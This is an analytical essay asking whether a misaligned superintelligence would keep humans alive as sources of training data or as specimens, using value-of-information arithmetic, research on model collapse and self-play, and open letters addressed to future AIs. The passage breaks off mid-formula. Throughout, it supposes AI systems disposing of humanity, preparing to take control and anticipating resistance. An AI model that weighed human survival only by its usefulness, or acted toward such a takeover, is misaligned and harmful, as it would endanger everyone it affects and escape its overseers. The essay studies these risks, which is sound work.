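# Would a superintelligence keep humans alive as sources of data and objects of study?

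## The question, the argument in steps, and the value of information

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Much of the writing on its dangers concerns misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals differ from those its makers intended. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of the field, point out that such an AI could be dangerous without being hostile, simply by being indifferent to human survival. Extra resources help with nearly any goal, and people take up land and energy that a powerful AI could use for something else.

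Some people reply that even an AI indifferent to humans would have a reason to keep them alive, because it could learn from them. Humans produce data, are the only known case of evolved minds that went on to build machines, and may be interesting to watch. Whether this reason would protect anyone depends on several separate claims, and on a distinction philosophers draw between two ways a thing can matter to an agent.

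Something has terminal value to an agent if the agent wants it for its own sake, and instrumental value if it helps the agent get something else it wants. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the deliberately silly example of an AI whose only aim is to fill the universe with tiny titanium cubes. For this AI, the cubes have terminal value, while mines, furnaces and a knowledge of metallurgy have instrumental value. Humans have no terminal value for it, and they have instrumental value only if they somehow help it achieve its aim.

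Greater intelligence would not obviously change that. Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which Sotala and Yampolskiy summarise, holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, including goals that people would find worthless. Other writers expect superior intelligence to lead to moral behaviour. The argument from study is attractive partly because its defenders don't have to settle that dispute. They can accept that the cube-maker's goal is to make cubes and still claim that it would keep humans.

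### Where the claim comes from

The English writer Samuel Butler made a related claim in 1863, according to *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018). He predicted that machines would outgrow their makers and that humans would become to machines what horses and dogs are to humans. Butler expected the machines to treat people kindly, since they would still rely on humans to feed them, repair them and produce their offspring.

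In 2012 Kaj Sotala was drafting the survey that he later published with Yampolskiy. He had only two sources, one of them Butler, for a section headed "They Will Need Us", so he asked the readers of an online forum for more. He already had enough citations for the claim that an AI would gain more by trading with humans than by destroying them. He wanted instead arguments that destroying humans would mean losing something essentially irreplaceable. One reader complained that a source almost 150 years old made the position look like a straw man. Another passed on a remark by the novelist Vernor Vinge, who thought of humans as a kind of backup system because people would work their way up to building machines again if all the machines went away. A third proposed that many kinds of superintelligence would study humans in order to anticipate aliens.

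More famous people have since defended the idea. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist with a formal theory of curiosity, expects curious AIs to be interested in the people they came from. Elon Musk has said that an AI determined to understand the universe would find humanity too interesting to wipe out.

Butler's machines keep people as workers. This is a different argument from keeping them as sources of data, and it stops applying at a different point, when there are enough capable robots to replace human labor. Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* debates when that will happen. It discusses how many robot bodies a self-sufficient AI would need, at a time when factories were making perhaps 10,000 a year, and whether robot thumbs have the dexterity and sense of touch for the work.

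Trade is not obviously a longer-lasting reason to keep humans alive. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite an example from the economist Gregory Clark. Britain had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924, after the combustion engine arrived. Clark observed that there was always some wage at which all the horses could have kept their jobs, but it was too low to pay for their feed. An AI could also design a better trading partner to replace humans, which no carter could do with a horse.

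Knowledge looks like a more promising reason for a superintelligence to keep humans alive than labour or trade. An engine can replace a horse at pulling a plough, but studying the engine teaches us little about horses. Similarly, if an AI wanted to learn about humans in particular, it is not obvious what could replace them.

### Five premises

To get from there to the survival of humanity, the argument needs all of the following.

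1. The AI wants knowledge about humans.
2. Living humans supply knowledge that nothing cheaper supplies.
3. The supply does not run out.
4. The knowledge is worth more than the best other use of the same resources.
5. To live on as a source of this knowledge is a kind of survival that people would want.

Premises 1 to 4 would give the AI a reason to keep some humans alive, but they don't establish how many. A biologist can learn a lot about a species from a few thousand animals, and an AI that reasoned the same way would have no use for the other eight billion people. Premise 5 is needed to show that survival would be good for the humans who were kept. It needs its own defence, because animals kept for study, such as laboratory mice, are not necessarily treated well.

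Premise 2 is about substitutes for living people. A substitute is anything that answers the researcher's questions about as well as living people do, using fewer resources. The two main candidates are records and simulations. A record is any stored description of people that is not running, from letters and video to a detailed brain scan. A simulation is a running model of people or societies, ranging from a set of statistics to a working copy of a brain. Premise 2 could well be true when a superintelligence first arrived and false some years later, once it had finished recording.

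Much of the optimism about the argument seems to come from treating premises 3 and 4 as one. There may always be something left to learn about people, but the AI must also prefer learning the next fact about them to everything else it could do with the same matter, energy and computing power, including studying something else. That preference depends on the value of the next fact and the resources needed to learn it, however valuable earlier facts were. Similarly, Clark's horses could still pull in 1924, even where their work no longer justified keeping them. The motive lapses, in this sense, when living humans no longer offer knowledge worth the resources needed to keep them, which can happen long before the knowledge runs out.

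### Three motives

Premise 1 hides a further complication, because an AI could want knowledge about humans for at least three reasons.

A superintelligence could want data from humans. Training data is the examples or experience that an AI's makers, or the AI itself, use to build its abilities, and people generate it whenever they write, choose, argue or grade someone's work. An AI with this motive would care about human output, and the same output from another source would serve it equally well.

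A superintelligence could want humans as specimens, meaning individuals that a researcher keeps because they represent a kind under study. The AI would be interested in humans as products of evolution that developed language and technology, and would hope to generalise from them to other minds or to its own origins. Output from another source could not replace the humans themselves, but a modest number of well-chosen individuals might be enough.

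Or the AI could be curious, in the sense that learning or novelty has terminal value for it, while data and specimens have only instrumental value. This motive is the least stable of the three, because the AI's interest in people lasts only while they are more rewarding to study than the alternatives. It might still seem the safest for humans, since it doesn't depend on their being useful.

Popular versions of the argument tend to mix these two claims. Someone who says an AI would find humans interesting may mean that it would find knowledge about them useful, or that it would enjoy that knowledge for its own sake, and the two claims need different evidence. The instrumental claim is easier to test because decision theorists have already worked out what knowledge is worth as a means, and their answer applies to a maker of titanium cubes as much as to a person.

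### What knowledge is worth as a means

The philosopher Brian Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, starts from the question why it is better to know something than nothing. Perhaps knowledge is an end in itself, he allows, but people also seek it in order to decide well. The value of information measures that second benefit. It is the result an agent expects if it learns first and then decides, minus the result it expects if it decides now. In symbols, for an experiment with possible results *e* and a choice among acts *a*:

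value of information = Σ P(*e*) · max EU(*a* given *e*) − max EU(*a*)

EU stands for expected utility, the average of an act's payoffs weighted by their probabilities. The first term is the expected utility of the best act given each possible result, averaged over the results. The second is the expected utility of the single act that looks best at present. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, traces the definition in print to a 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson; Frank Ramsey had the idea in notes he never published, and David Blackwell and I. J. Good gave versions of it later.

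Now suppose an AI is choosing between two designs for probes that it will build in large numbers and that may one day meet other civilisations. Which design works depends on a fact about how evolved minds behave. The AI gets 100 if it picks the design that works and 0 otherwise. Based on what it already knows, the first design has a 60% chance of being the one that works, and the second has a 40% chance.

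If the AI decides now, it picks the first design and can expect 60. If it could learn the truth beforehand, it would pick correctly either way and get 100. The difference is 40, so all possible research on this question is worth at most 40 to this AI.

Real studies make mistakes, so suppose the AI can run one that gives the right answer 80% of the time, whichever design is right. With probability 0.56 the study favors the first design, and the AI's confidence in that design rises from 60% to about 86%. With probability 0.44 it favors the second, and the AI's confidence in the second rises to about 73%. In both cases the AI does best to follow the study, so it chooses the right design 80% of the time. The study therefore raises its expected payoff by 20, to 80. All later evidence combined, however much there is, can add at most another 20.

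(That 20 is an average taken before the first result is in. If the study has pointed to the first design, complete certainty would add about 14; if it has pointed to the second, about 27.)

Suppose next that the first study stands for everything the AI can learn from records it already holds, such as libraries, video and medical files. Living people are then useful only for what the AI can't learn from those records. If keeping them for further research on this question costs 30, the AI stops, whatever it found in the records, even though it still has a chance of between one in seven and about one in four of being wrong. It could learn more about humans, but what it would learn is worth less than 30.

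*I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (2011) does the same calculation for an investor choosing between a bond worth 1 for certain and a stock worth 3 with probability two thirds and a loss otherwise. The stock's expected value is only two thirds, so an uninformed investor buys the bond. Knowing the outcome in advance raises the investor's expected value to 7/3, so the information is worth 4/3. The paper then considers information that an agent gets by computing, when computing uses resources. This bears directly on premise 2, because a mind that can think using far fewer resources than any human has another alternative to making new observations, which is to think longer about the ones it has.

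### Two lessons and their limits

Knowledge that changes no decision has no instrumental value. Suppose a weaker study is right only 55% of the time, and its result favors the second design. The AI's confidence in the first design falls from 60% to about 55%. It has learned something true about the state of its evidence, but it still builds the first design. In this example, a study with accuracy *q* (as a percentage, and at least 50) is worth *q* minus 60 when that is positive, and nothing otherwise. Skyrms gives the general condition that the gain is zero if every possible result leads to the same act, or if the agent is already certain what the result will be. There may be endless facts about humans that a cube-maker doesn't know, from the grammar of dead languages to the causes of the First World War. Each has instrumental value only if it has some chance of changing what the AI does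 about cubes.

One objection is that nobody can tell in advance which facts will matter. *If Anyone Builds It* responds with the example of a curious person who digs up an odd-looking patch of dirt for no particular reason and finds treasure. A mind without curiosity could notice that such investigations sometimes turn up something valuable, and set aside resources for them. By the same reasoning, an AI could take unforeseen uses into account, weighted by their probability. It might therefore put some effort into facts about humans that have no known use. It would weigh the possible benefit against the resources required, as it would for anything else, and it might get most of that benefit by storing the facts.

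The other lesson is that the total value of information has an upper limit. Pettigrew sets out Hosiasson's general result that if one way of gathering evidence is at least as informative as another, its expected value is at least as high. Nothing is more informative than the whole truth, so no programme of research can be worth more than learning the whole truth would be. *The Effects of Perfect and Sample Information on Fuzzy Utilities in Decision-Making* (2013) proves the same ordering for agents whose payoffs are fuzzy numbers, which are vague quantities without a single exact value. For these agents too, perfect information is worth at least as much as any experiment, and any experiment is worth at least zero.

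A new study can add more than the previous one even when the total is capped. If the AI in the example repeats its 80% study with new, independent subjects, its expectation rises from 80 after the first study to 83.2, 89.6 and 91.1 after the next three. The second study adds little because it changes the AI's choice only when the first study favored the second design and the new result contradicts it. The third adds twice as much because it can settle a disagreement between the first two. Someone defending the long-term study of humans could fairly say that a period of small gains does not prove that the research is finished. But the gains after the first study can never total more than 20, so they must eventually become negligible.

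A ceiling on the value of information is not necessarily low. If the prize were the use of a galaxy instead of 100 points, 40% of it would be enormous, and the resources needed to sustain a human population would be trivial by comparison. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) studies what happens when an agent faces an additional choice whose payoffs are added to those of the original. Information never has negative value for the new choice, so the agent values it at least as much as before. A superintelligence would presumably face a very large number of decisions. This is probably the best mathematical support for the instrumental argument, but it supports only premise 1. A decision makes studying humans more valuable only if facts about humans bear on it, and living humans add value only through facts that the AI cannot get using fewer resources.

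Skyrms spells out the theorem's conditions. Gathering the information must use no resources, or the agent must subtract their value from the benefit. The agent must expect to draw the right conclusions from what it learns and to act on them. And the experiment must not change the relevant state of the world. Skyrms illustrates this last condition with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello, who has to keep a match dry, says he is sure it is dry because he lit it a little while ago. Research on people can also use up part of what there was to learn, as when a scan destroys the brain it records or an experiment alters the society under observation. A careful AI would therefore have some reason to hold back untouched subjects for questions it had not yet thought of, though the expected benefit would still have to outweigh the resources needed to keep them.

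The guarantee also holds only in expectation. Pettigrew gives an example about the weather. Staying indoors is worth 8, and going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, with each equally likely. Going out averages 7, so it is better to stay in. Someone who then learns that it is not raining will revise the average to 10, go out, meet the wind and end up with 6. The information was accurate but left them worse off. It was still worth seeking beforehand, because the possible gains, weighted by probability, outweigh the possible losses. An AI deciding whether to keep humans for study would likewise have to estimate the value of the research before knowing what it will find. It could reasonably expect the research to be worthwhile, keep people for generations and learn nothing useful. It could also reasonably expect the opposite, dispose of them and lose the one fact it would have needed.

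This arithmetic does not apply to an AI that values learning for its own sake. Such an AI can value a fact about humans even when the fact changes none of its designs and brings it no other benefit.

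## Humans as training data

Today's leading AI systems learned most of what they can do from people. Developers usually train them in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection, most of it written by humans. In reinforcement learning, the model then attempts tasks, and training strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this second stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and act as assistants. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, nevertheless attributes most of the intelligence to pretraining in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, and describes the other methods as mostly harnessing what pretraining produces.

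People supply AI with three kinds of data. The first is text and recordings that already exist. The second is new behaviour, meaning whatever people write, say, buy and choose from now on. The third is judgments that developers treat as the standard of correctness, such as a rater's decision about which of two answers is better. An AI can copy the existing text and recordings and keep them after the people who made them are dead. Only new behaviour and new judgments require living people, so an argument for keeping humans as a source of data has to show that a superintelligence would need one of those.

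### How much human text there is

The best-known estimate of the stock comes from the research group Epoch AI. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates that there are about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text written by humans, with a 90% confidence interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. (A token is a fragment of text, on average about 0.8 of an English word.) The figure covers only text good enough to train on, and it allows for models training on the same text more than once. The paper's 80% confidence interval for when developers would be using all of it was 2026 to 2032, a period that has now begun. In 2022, the researchers had forecast that high-quality text would run out by 2024. They changed their forecast after other groups found that carefully filtered web pages could be better training material than books and scientific papers, and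 that repetition did little harm.

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) estimates that web data grows 3% a year, while the computing power used for pretraining quadruples. Developers have therefore tried to make models learn more from the same text. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) describes earlier work which found that up to four passes over the same text are almost as good as fresh text, but that new data helps more after that. *Pre-training under infinite compute* tests a method that combines the predictions of several larger models, and estimates that with 200 million tokens this method matches what the standard one could do with about five times as much text.

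Better use of the stock of human text also explains a good deal of past progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of text collections and model designs from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, compared with 3.7 times for better designs. The later collections were better mainly because their makers scraped more of the web and filtered it more cleverly. Patel and Han warn that data quality may matter less for large models, and they did not test whether machine-made text can extend the supply.

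Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the ability of OpenAI's models to predict a fixed sample of the company's own code has improved about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. If the web grows by 3% a year, a surge of new human writing can hardly explain the speedup.

Public text is only a small part of what people produce, however. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan et al., 2025), a critical review of research on machine-made training data, cites a 2024 estimate by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company's models were generating about 100 billion words a day, roughly a thousandth of humanity's output. That would mean people were producing around 100 trillion words a day, presumably mostly in unrecorded conversations. Less than three days of this would equal Epoch's whole stock. An AI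 that needed more human language could get it quickly from living people. Whether it would need more depends on what else it could learn from.

### Model collapse

The obvious replacement for human text is synthetic data, meaning text or other material generated by a model. An experiment published in *Nature* seemed to show that synthetic data would be an inadequate substitute. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained a series of models, each on the output of the one before, and found that performance declined over the generations, which they called model collapse.

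In the simplest case, rare words disappear by chance alone. Suppose a collection has 1,000 sentences, and one of them contains a rare dialect word. A model learns all the frequencies perfectly and then writes 1,000 new sentences. The probability that none of them contains the word is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. For a word that appears in one sentence out of every hundred, the probability is about 1 in 23,000. If the rare word is missing, the next model, trained only on the new sentences, gives it a probability of zero, and no later model can bring it back. If the word survives, it can still be lost the same way in the next round.

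Rare cases therefore tend to disappear first, and losses are permanent. Shumailov and colleagues prove that if the process continues long enough, it ends with a model that produces only one item. Real models also make errors because they cannot fit their data perfectly, so later generations start to produce things that the original model never would.

In the experiment on language, Shumailov and colleagues further trained OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on a collection of Wikipedia articles. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block. They trained the next generation on this artificial text, which was as long as the real collection, and repeated the process for nine generations. Training on the real articles had reduced perplexity, a measure of the model's uncertainty about the next token, from 115 to 34. A perplexity of 34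 means roughly that the model is as uncertain as if there were 34 equally likely next tokens. When the researchers kept none of the real text, perplexity in later generations was about 20 to 28 points higher. Given a passage about the builders of medieval church towers, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

In another version of the experiment, the researchers mixed a random tenth of the original articles into the training data for every generation, and the decline was minor. They reused existing articles, so nobody had to write new ones.

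In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on a collection of simple children's stories, had each model write a new collection of the same size, and trained the next model from scratch. Later models got worse when the new stories replaced the old ones, but did as well as the first model or slightly better when the researchers added the new stories to all the earlier ones. The larger collection alone did not explain the difference, because models trained on equally large collections of purely synthetic stories still got worse, though more slowly.

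They also proved a result for a much simpler kind of model, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If *c* is the error of the first model, the expected error after *n* rounds is:

replacing the data: *c* · *n*

adding to the data: *c* · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²), which is always less than 1.65 · *c*

After 100 rounds, replacing the data each time has multiplied the error by 100, while accumulating it has multiplied the error by about 1.63. Accumulating adds less error because each new batch makes up a smaller share of the collection. In round ten the new batch is a tenth of the data, and because the measure is squared error, its noise contributes only a hundredth as much as the noise in the original batch. No real data enters after the first round, so in this model a fixed stock of real data is enough to keep the error bounded, however many rounds follow.

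The evidence from the larger models is a little weaker. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the children's stories used as the real data. In a similar experiment with photographs of faces, error still rose slowly when the data accumulated, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses.

More recent work has not ended the disagreement, partly because researchers mean different things by collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. They argue that the alarming results mostly assume that developers throw away all their data after training each model, which no one does. However, *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) argues that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse, and *Context Collapse* (2026) reports a theoretical result in which 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving. These claims are compatible with those of Gerstgrasser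 and colleagues, because a model may gain nothing from further data, and so do worse than it would have with purely human text, without its error growing from one generation to the next. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is inevitable if synthetic data replaces real data, but also finds that keeping as little as 1% real data changes this outcome.

Schaeffer and colleagues expect models to lose some rare cases even under realistic conditions, though they don't know how many or how fast. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) notes that the feedback loop disproportionately damages the representation of minority groups, and develops a way to forecast when a model's coverage of a rare category will fall below a chosen level. For a superintelligence, though, this is mainly a reason to preserve its archive,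 because a rare dialect word in the original collection is still there however many synthetic sentences the AI adds.

New web text is getting harder to use as a source of human data because AI writes a growing share of it. Chavda (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, reports that the Pew Research Center ran a detection program on 10,000 English-language web pages collected in July 2026 and found significant signs of AI authorship in 10% of them. Among new pages the share is about one in three, according to *Creeping AI*, a newspaper report (Jassem, 2026). An old copy of the web is a better source of purely human text, and Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the leading developers already have one.

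### Learning from results that a machine can check

Besides training on synthetic text, an AI can learn without human data by trial and error in some subjects, because a machine can check whether its answers are right. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, became better than any human at chess and Go by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. Researchers have since adapted this method, called self-play, to language models.

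In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a single model both invents programming problems and solves them. Each problem involves a program, an input and the resulting output, and the model must work out one of these from the other two. A computer checks the answer by running the code, so no person has to mark it. The model also earns a reward for inventing useful problems. The reward is 1 minus the share of attempts that succeed, except that a problem the model always or never solves earns nothing. A problem it solves once in eight tries therefore earns 0.875, and one it solves half the time earns 0.5. This rule pushes the model towards problems it can barely solve, which become harder as it improves.

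The trained model had a higher average score across coding and mathematics than comparable models that had practised on tens of thousands of examples chosen by people. Two versions improved by 10.9 and 15.2 percentage points in mathematics, although their self-play used only code. The "zero" in the title means that the self-play used no human-made tasks, but both versions began as Qwen models already pretrained on a large body of text, and the self-play built on what they had learned from it.

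Training on human-made tasks still has some advantage over self-play, in which a model sets its own tasks. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) applied self-play to agents that do errands in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. A model with 30 billion parameters scored 59.67 after self-play and 62.65 after training on the full set of human-made tasks. The gap was wider in the other comparisons. Self-play followed by training on human-made tasks also worked well, which suggests that, for now, developers would rather have both.

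Results that a machine can check have also become important in commercial systems. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3. The two models predicted text about equally well after pretraining, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a capability index and o3 scored 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

In mathematics, a proof checker can do what the computer does for code. This program accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, so an AI can try any number of proofs and learn from the ones that pass. In the physical sciences, experiments serve the same purpose. If the titanium-cube maker wants a stronger alloy, it can make a thousand alloys and measure how much force it takes to break each one. Experiments are slower than running code and use more materials, but the AI can still learn from the results without consulting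 a person.

For these reasons, a superintelligence's past reliance on human data would be weak evidence that it still needed humans to supply more. It would probably have started from human text, as the Qwen models did, and it might have been impossible to build any other way. But it would retain what it learned from that text, and the text itself would remain in storage. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a superintelligence might learn little more from tasks set by humans.

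Some people reply that human input would stay useful because it differs from what an AI would come up with. *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, another page of the online companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, answers that a superintelligence could get more variety, for less energy, by designing many different AI minds. This seems right if the AI wants variety in general. It could not learn what a particular group of people thinks from designed minds, but it would need a reason to care about that.

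### When new human behaviour would still matter

Judgments are the part of human data that a program finds hardest to replace. No program can run a joke to see whether it is funny or compile a poem to see whether it moves anyone. But these are questions about how people react. A bridge stands or falls whatever an engineer thinks of it, and an engineer's opinion is useful mainly because it comes sooner than the collapse. A superintelligence could presumably make that kind of early judgment better than the engineer. (An AI whose goal was human approval itself would be a different case, because it would want the approval and not just the data.)

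Living people also know many things that nobody has written down, such as how to keep an old machine running. A new superintelligence might have good reason to watch an experienced technician do this, but only until it had watched enough or had worked out how to build a better machine.

The best argument for a lasting need for human data is that language, tastes and markets keep changing. A model trained on text up to 2026 will not know the slang of 2040 or how shoppers will respond to a product nobody has invented yet. Shumailov and colleagues argue that developers must preserve the original human data and keep getting new data that language models did not generate. They expect records of genuine human interactions with AI to become more valuable. This is surely correct for a company that sells AI to the public. People respond to each other and to the AI, so the company may never finish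 learning about its customers.

But the company needs the data because it has customers. A shopkeeper records what people buy in order to decide what to stock, and once the shop has closed for good, even a perfect sales forecast is worthless. Similarly, an AI that had disposed of humanity would have no use for the slang of 2040, because nobody would be left to speak it. The value of information about human behaviour comes from decisions that involve humans. An AI that already has some reason to live alongside people will want to keep up with them, but that wish can't be what gives it the reason.

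For a while, an AI might have a reason to keep people alive as sources of new data. If it still relied on them to run power stations and chip factories, it would want to predict what they would do, and old data would not be enough. In that period, its need for labour would protect people, and it would need the data because it needed the labour. An AI preparing to take control would also want new data so that it could anticipate resistance, but that need would not protect anyone.

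The circularity disappears if humans are evidence about something else, as they were for the AI choosing between probe designs. What that AI learned from people could affect its decisions even if it had no other dealings with them, but it would be studying them as specimens rather than for their output.

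## Humans as specimens of evolved minds

As far as anyone knows, evolution has produced a technological civilisation only once. An AI that wanted to understand how this happens would have one case to study, which would also be its own origin. Chakrabarti (2025) makes this argument in an open letter to future AIs. Humans are a real example of an advanced evolved species, so data about them might help the AI if it ever met other biological intelligences that act in groups.

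The titanium-cube maker would not care about evolution for its own sake, but humans are evidence relevant to some of its practical problems. It might want to know which conditions favour language and tool use, how long each step in the evolution of minds takes, and whether one step tends to lead to the next. The answers would help it estimate how many alien rivals it has and what they are like.

It might also want to know how values form. Natural selection favoured whatever led people's ancestors to leave descendants, yet people use contraception and enter monasteries. An AI that builds other AIs risks a similar mismatch between what it selects for and what they want. *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* (Miller, Häggström and colleagues, 2023), another letter to a future AI, points out that the speed of light would limit a superintelligence's control over distant agents it had created, and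 that their goals might come to differ from its own. A cube-maker sending probes to other stars could learn something from humans, whose goals have already diverged from what evolution selected for.

Finally, an AI that learned from human writing may have picked up human mistakes, and knowing more about humans could help it find those mistakes.

Humanity's existence is weak evidence about how common civilisations are, because any AI that a civilisation built will find a civilisation in its past, whether they arise on one planet in ten or one in a trillion. The AI could learn more from the details of human history. For example, people in several parts of the world began farming independently, which suggests that farming comes fairly easily to a species that has developed as far as humans had by then. But much of this evidence is in rocks, genomes and archaeological sites, which the AI could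 study even if no humans were alive.

### The 2012 exchange

*Wanted*, Sotala's request for "They Will Need Us" arguments, led to a long debate about the suggestion that a superintelligence would study humans to anticipate aliens. The participant who made this suggestion expected a broad range of superintelligences, even one that wanted only gold atoms, to preserve their history and study their origins intensely. The participant did not claim that all superintelligences would do this, or even 99% of those that people were likely to build.

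One critic accepted the motive but thought it would be weak. The critic argued that an interstellar civilisation would spend only a tiny portion of its resources on such research, because further effort to model aliens would yield fewer and fewer insights, and even fewer that the AI could act on. The critic also doubted that the subjects would live long or well.

Even a tiny portion of a superintelligence's resources could still support many people. Turchin (2021), in *Message to Any Future AI*, calculates that an AI controlling a galaxy could give humanity the energy of 100,000 stars by spending a millionth of its resources. Diminishing returns show that the research budget would be small compared with everything else the AI does, but not that it would be too small for humans to live on.

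Another critic asked why the AI would need living people for long, since a single generation, a very short time for such an AI, should provide more than enough data. A defender of the idea thought the AI would more likely need them for billions of years. The defender argued that aliens might threaten the AI's existence, and that humans could teach it a great deal about what aliens are like, which would take very long to learn in full.

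A critic replied that being inexhaustible is not enough, since premise 4, about the best use of resources, would still need support. The defender did not try to prove that premise, and argued instead that history is valuable and cannot be replaced once lost.

History seems irreplaceable. Many different pasts could have led to the same present, so even a superintelligence could not work out from the present exactly what happened. But the usual way to protect information is to copy it. The defender worried that a series of early wars might destroy the historical record before the AI had backed it up properly, but admitted that this was unlikely. Irreplaceability is therefore a good reason for an AI not to destroy anything it has not yet recorded, but a much weaker reason to keep people alive afterwards, unless they can provide information that its records lack.

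Critics also suggested other things for the AI to study:

- **Other AIs.** They would exist anyway, so studying them would take fewer resources, and they could be more varied than humans. If machines usually replace their makers, most of the aliens that the AI meets will be machines too.
- **Animals.** They provide evidence about biological evolution, and experiments on how intelligence evolves might teach the AI more than experiments on minds that have already evolved.
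- **Purpose-built life forms.** The AI could design them to test a hypothesis, whereas it can only observe human history passively.
- **A few humans, simulated or raised for the purpose.** This might be cheaper than preserving or recreating a whole history, and the AI could try many scenarios instead of the single one that happened.

Other AIs are probably the strongest of these rivals, but those from Earth all have human makers, and most of them learned from human text. What an alien AI wants may depend on what its makers were like, and a superintelligence can't learn how much that varies by studying only AIs that share one origin. The defender similarly argued that studying animals but not humans would miss some of the most interesting parts of the AI's own origin story. The defender mostly had no objection to raising humans for experiments, so the position did not require humanity as it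 now exists to survive, only that the AI keep or create some humans. The defender also conceded that human history would become less important once the AI had met advanced aliens, though this seemed unlikely to happen soon.

### Letters to future AIs

Several writers have since put such arguments to the AI itself, in open letters they hope it will read early in its development. Turchin, a Russian transhumanist, suggests that humans could help an AI simulate the human past. The AI could then estimate how likely its own development had been, investigate why no aliens are visible, and predict what kinds of alien AI it might meet. In proto.life's *5 Ways to Save Humanity from a Malicious AI*, he adds that an AI preparing for a war in space would need some idea of how many civilisations exist and what types they are.

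Turchin also estimates how much material keeping people alive would require. A space station for all of humanity, at ten tons per person, would weigh about 100 billion tons, less than one part in 100 billion of the easily available solid matter in the solar system. A small group would need a base of several thousand tons at most. Storing information about humans would take only a few milligrams of advanced computing material, roughly a trillion times less than the base. On these figures, an AI could spare the material for a living population, but a record would need far less. Turchin therefore asks that an AI determined to kill people at least freeze or scan their brains, so that it could bring them back if it found a use for them.

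*An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* relies less on science. Its main argument of this kind is that an AI planning to turn planets into computers will learn far more than it knows now and may discover a reason to want humans, and recreating them could take more resources than keeping them. The letter also offers a continued supply of training data and asks for a few more centuries for people to look for ways to be useful.

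A commenter, replying in the role of an AI that cares only about making squiggles, said it would probably keep humans while it was unsure whether they could help, since this would take few resources. But the commenter added that working out the best strategy would be the AI's top priority, and its uncertainty would not last long. This seems right to the extent that the AI can settle the question by thinking. If the answer depends on what it finds in distant space, the uncertainty could last a very long time.

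Another critic answered the letter with an essay advising the AI. The critic accepted that keeping a small, genetically viable human population might be a sensible hedge against some future discovery. But the critic argued that a few thousand humans in a space habitat would provide the same benefits as billions on Earth, just as people can conserve three-toed sloths without supporting a billion of them.

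A reader of Turchin's 2017 version of *Message to Any Future AI* objected that people whose lives are at stake would argue for their survival whether or not the arguments were true, so an AI should give them little weight. Turchin replied that it should still analyse the arguments before discounting them. Both points are reasonable. An AI can ignore the writers' sincerity and estimate for itself what humans could teach it, but it would then have little need for the letter. Turchin puts the chance that such a message would make an unsafe AI safer at around 1%. James Miller, who co-wrote the 2023 letter, places more hope in the underlying idea. In *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?*, he estimates humanity's chances of survival at between 10% and 40%, and thinks they depend mainly on whether even unaligned superintelligences would see a practical benefit in preserving people.

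Specimens can also be valuable because someone else wants them. Turchin suggests that an AI might trade information about humans with alien AIs. *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, part of Yudkowsky and Soares's online companion, describes a similar possibility and calls it the most plausible story its authors know in which humanity goes on living after such an AI. In this story, the AI keeps records of humans rather than living people, its probes meet aliens, and the aliens buy a copy of the records and run digital humans for their own purposes.

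### What one more specimen is worth

The comparison with sloths raises the question of how many specimens a researcher needs. Suppose the AI wants to know what proportion of people have some trait. If half the population has it, the proportion in a random sample of *n* people will be within about 98/√*n* percentage points of the true one in 95 samples out of 100. (The margin is smaller for other traits.) With 10,000 people the margin is just under one percentage point. The size of the population makes almost no difference, so a sample of 10,000 represents eight billion people about as well as it represents a large city.

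Halving the margin takes four times as many people. Adding one person to the 10,000 narrows it by about 0.00005 of a percentage point.

An AI with good medical records could study a rare trait by choosing a few dozen people who have it. If one person in a million has the trait, there would be about 8,000 such people in the world to choose from. Random sampling would require many more people. A sample of 10,000 would have only a 1% chance of including anyone with the trait, and the AI would need about three million people for a 95% chance.

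For questions about evolved minds in general, extra humans help even less, because they all come from the same evolutionary history. Suppose the AI wants to estimate the average of some trait, such as willingness to cooperate with strangers, across all civilisations. If it studies *m* individuals from each of *k* civilisations, its expected squared error is

*B*/*k* + *W*/(*k* · *m*)

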